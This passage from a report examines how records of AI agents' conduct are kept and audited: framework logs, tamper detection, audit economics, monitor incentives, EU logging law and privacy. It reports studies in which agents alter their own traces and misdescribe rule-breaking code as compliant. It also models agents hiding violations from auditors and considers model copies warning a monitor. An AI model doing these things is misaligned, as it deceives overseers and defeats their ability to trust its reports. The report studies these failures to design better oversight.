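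ATI's checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, which is negligible next to an AI model's response time of a second or more. Nguyen and Husain did not test ATI under heavy load, and they simulated all eight organisations in a single process. Audita's analysis of causes may need much more computation in large incidents, because the general problem is NP-hard and the work can grow very quickly with the number of messages.

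### The software that writes the record

All these designs rely on the software around an AI model to report accurately what the agent did. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The best three keep append-only logs, but write those logs themselves. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects and argues that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

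Logs can have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model made several at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of runs, it dropped messages for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28, and the records still looked complete.

Careful readers often miss such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and gave readers both the originals and the altered copies. The AI model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other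 than the agent's own words.

Comparing the record with a second one kept outside the agent's software works much better, but the company running the agent might falsify both. The AI model provider's own records can then provide another check. In one set of 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 exchanges with the model exactly matched the outside record. In the server purchase, the buyer's AI provider could confirm what the buyer's agent had read and written.

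The provider's copy doesn't help if the software also gives the model false information. Dai and colleagues tested this by making the software report to the model that a failed test had passed, so the false result also appeared in the record of the model's messages. A separate log of the programs that had run revealed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

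Tests in 2026 found that agents with write access to their own traces can alter them. Denying them write access to the log prevents this, but agents can still disguise what they did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of AI models that cheat on programming tasks, the agents could not alter the log. They still described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of solutions.

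Closer monitoring may encourage this. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from October 2026, the economists Gans and Holden find that more frequent audits can deter some violations but also increase concealment of the rest.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can gain 1.5 from a minor violation or 3.5 from a serious one, and loses 10 if an audit exposes the violation. Audits expose every open violation but only one in five hidden ones, and the agent loses 1 by hiding a violation.

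With a 10% chance of an audit, an open violation carries an expected penalty of 1. Hiding it would raise the expected loss to 1.2, so the agent commits both violations openly. If the chance of an audit rises to 40%, the expected loss is 4 for an open violation and 1.8 for a hidden one. The minor violation is no longer worthwhile, but the agent can still gain 1.7 by committing the serious one and hiding it. The chance that an audit exposes the serious violation falls from 10% to 8%, even though audits are four times as frequent.

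In this example, if a second record let auditors expose four in five hidden violations, the expected loss from hiding one would be 4.2 at the higher audit rate. Neither violation would then be worthwhile, a result that more audits alone could not achieve.

More monitoring can also overwhelm the people who review its results. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily transactions are violations, and an AI monitor flags 90 of them along with 1% of the honest transactions. Reviewers then face about 1,090 cases. If they can handle 200 a day, they will reach only about 17 of the 90 flagged violations. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about 190 cases and the reviewers could reach all 90.

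### Giving monitors a reason to look

If agents nearly always follow the rules, a monitor can report "no violation" without checking and nearly always be right. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposes that someone secretly arrange occasional violations and reward the monitor for reporting them.

Suppose checking a transaction costs the monitor 1, and an organiser plants a harmless violation in 5% of transactions. The monitor receives 24 for each one it finds and pays 2 for each false alarm. If there are no other violations, its average earnings per transaction are:

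- 0.05 × 24 − 1 = 0.2 if it checks
- 0 if it reports "no violation" without looking
- 0.05 × 24 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.7 if it reports a violation without looking

The monitor therefore does best by checking. But the scheme fails if the monitor can tell planted violations from real ones, or if the agent that commits a planted violation warns the monitor. Such warnings may be hard to prevent if both are copies of the same model.

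Someone also has to arrange the tests and pay the rewards. A marketplace operator could do this, but agents in an open environment have no obvious organiser. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) likewise assumes a principal that can commit to an audit policy and penalise false claims. Agents of equal strength would first have to create such a role and agree on who should fill it.

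### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask suppliers for access. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but these duties would probably not apply to an agent that buys servers.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Du and Chen describe the logging obligation, which is one of these duties, as already in force.

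Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the Act does not require blockchains or cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore comply with an ordinary log that it controls. The logging duties also don't entitle its trading partners to read that log. These duties may make records of agents' conduct more common, but they don't by themselves require companies to share those records or give up control of them.

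### Privacy, trade secrets and power

Logs can reveal a lot even if their contents are secret. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that certificates and audit logs may expose which organisations work together and how they communicate. A supplier that sees a customer's agent contact five rival suppliers in one afternoon can guess that the customer wants to leave. One solution is to show entries only to the parties involved and publish only a combined root for each batch.

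That protects the log, but agents may still disclose secrets in the messages it records. Reid and colleagues note that agents instructed to keep information private often reveal it while explaining their decisions. A permanent log would preserve these disclosures. A company can make old entries unreadable by destroying the encryption keys, although Bindschaedler and colleagues are not sure that this would always satisfy European privacy law.

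Companies also have commercial reasons not to log everything. An agent's reasoning could show a competitor how it negotiates and the highest price it would pay. The Flight Recorder leaves out reasoning, partly because AI providers may forbid customers to log it. This protects trade secrets but removes evidence that Reid and colleagues recommend using to detect price-fixing. As a compromise, a company could store the reasoning privately and log only its hash. If a court later demanded the text, it could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the text since it was logged.

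Shared records of sales could also help sellers enforce a cartel, as the lysine producers' scorecards did. To reduce this risk, Reid and colleagues recommend that a marketplace hide rivals' transactions from sellers and watch for suspicious price patterns itself. But this gives the marketplace more power. If it also sells its own goods, it could use its competitors' records against them. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants, so their analysis omits this conflict of interest.

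AI providers could gain similar power. If they serve as witnesses, a few companies would hold evidence about a large share of transactions between agents. They already process the agents' messages, so using their copies in disputes need not give them new data, but it would give them a reason to keep the data longer.

Dividing the work among several organisations limits what any one of them can do. In ATI, each organisation can vouch only for its own agents, so a corrupt one can't forge identities for the others' agents. But if someone steals an agent's key, the other organisations won't all reject it until each has heard about the theft. The Flight Recorder also avoids a central log operator, by using a blockchain, but two companies that disagree about a purchase still need someone to decide between them and enforce the decision.
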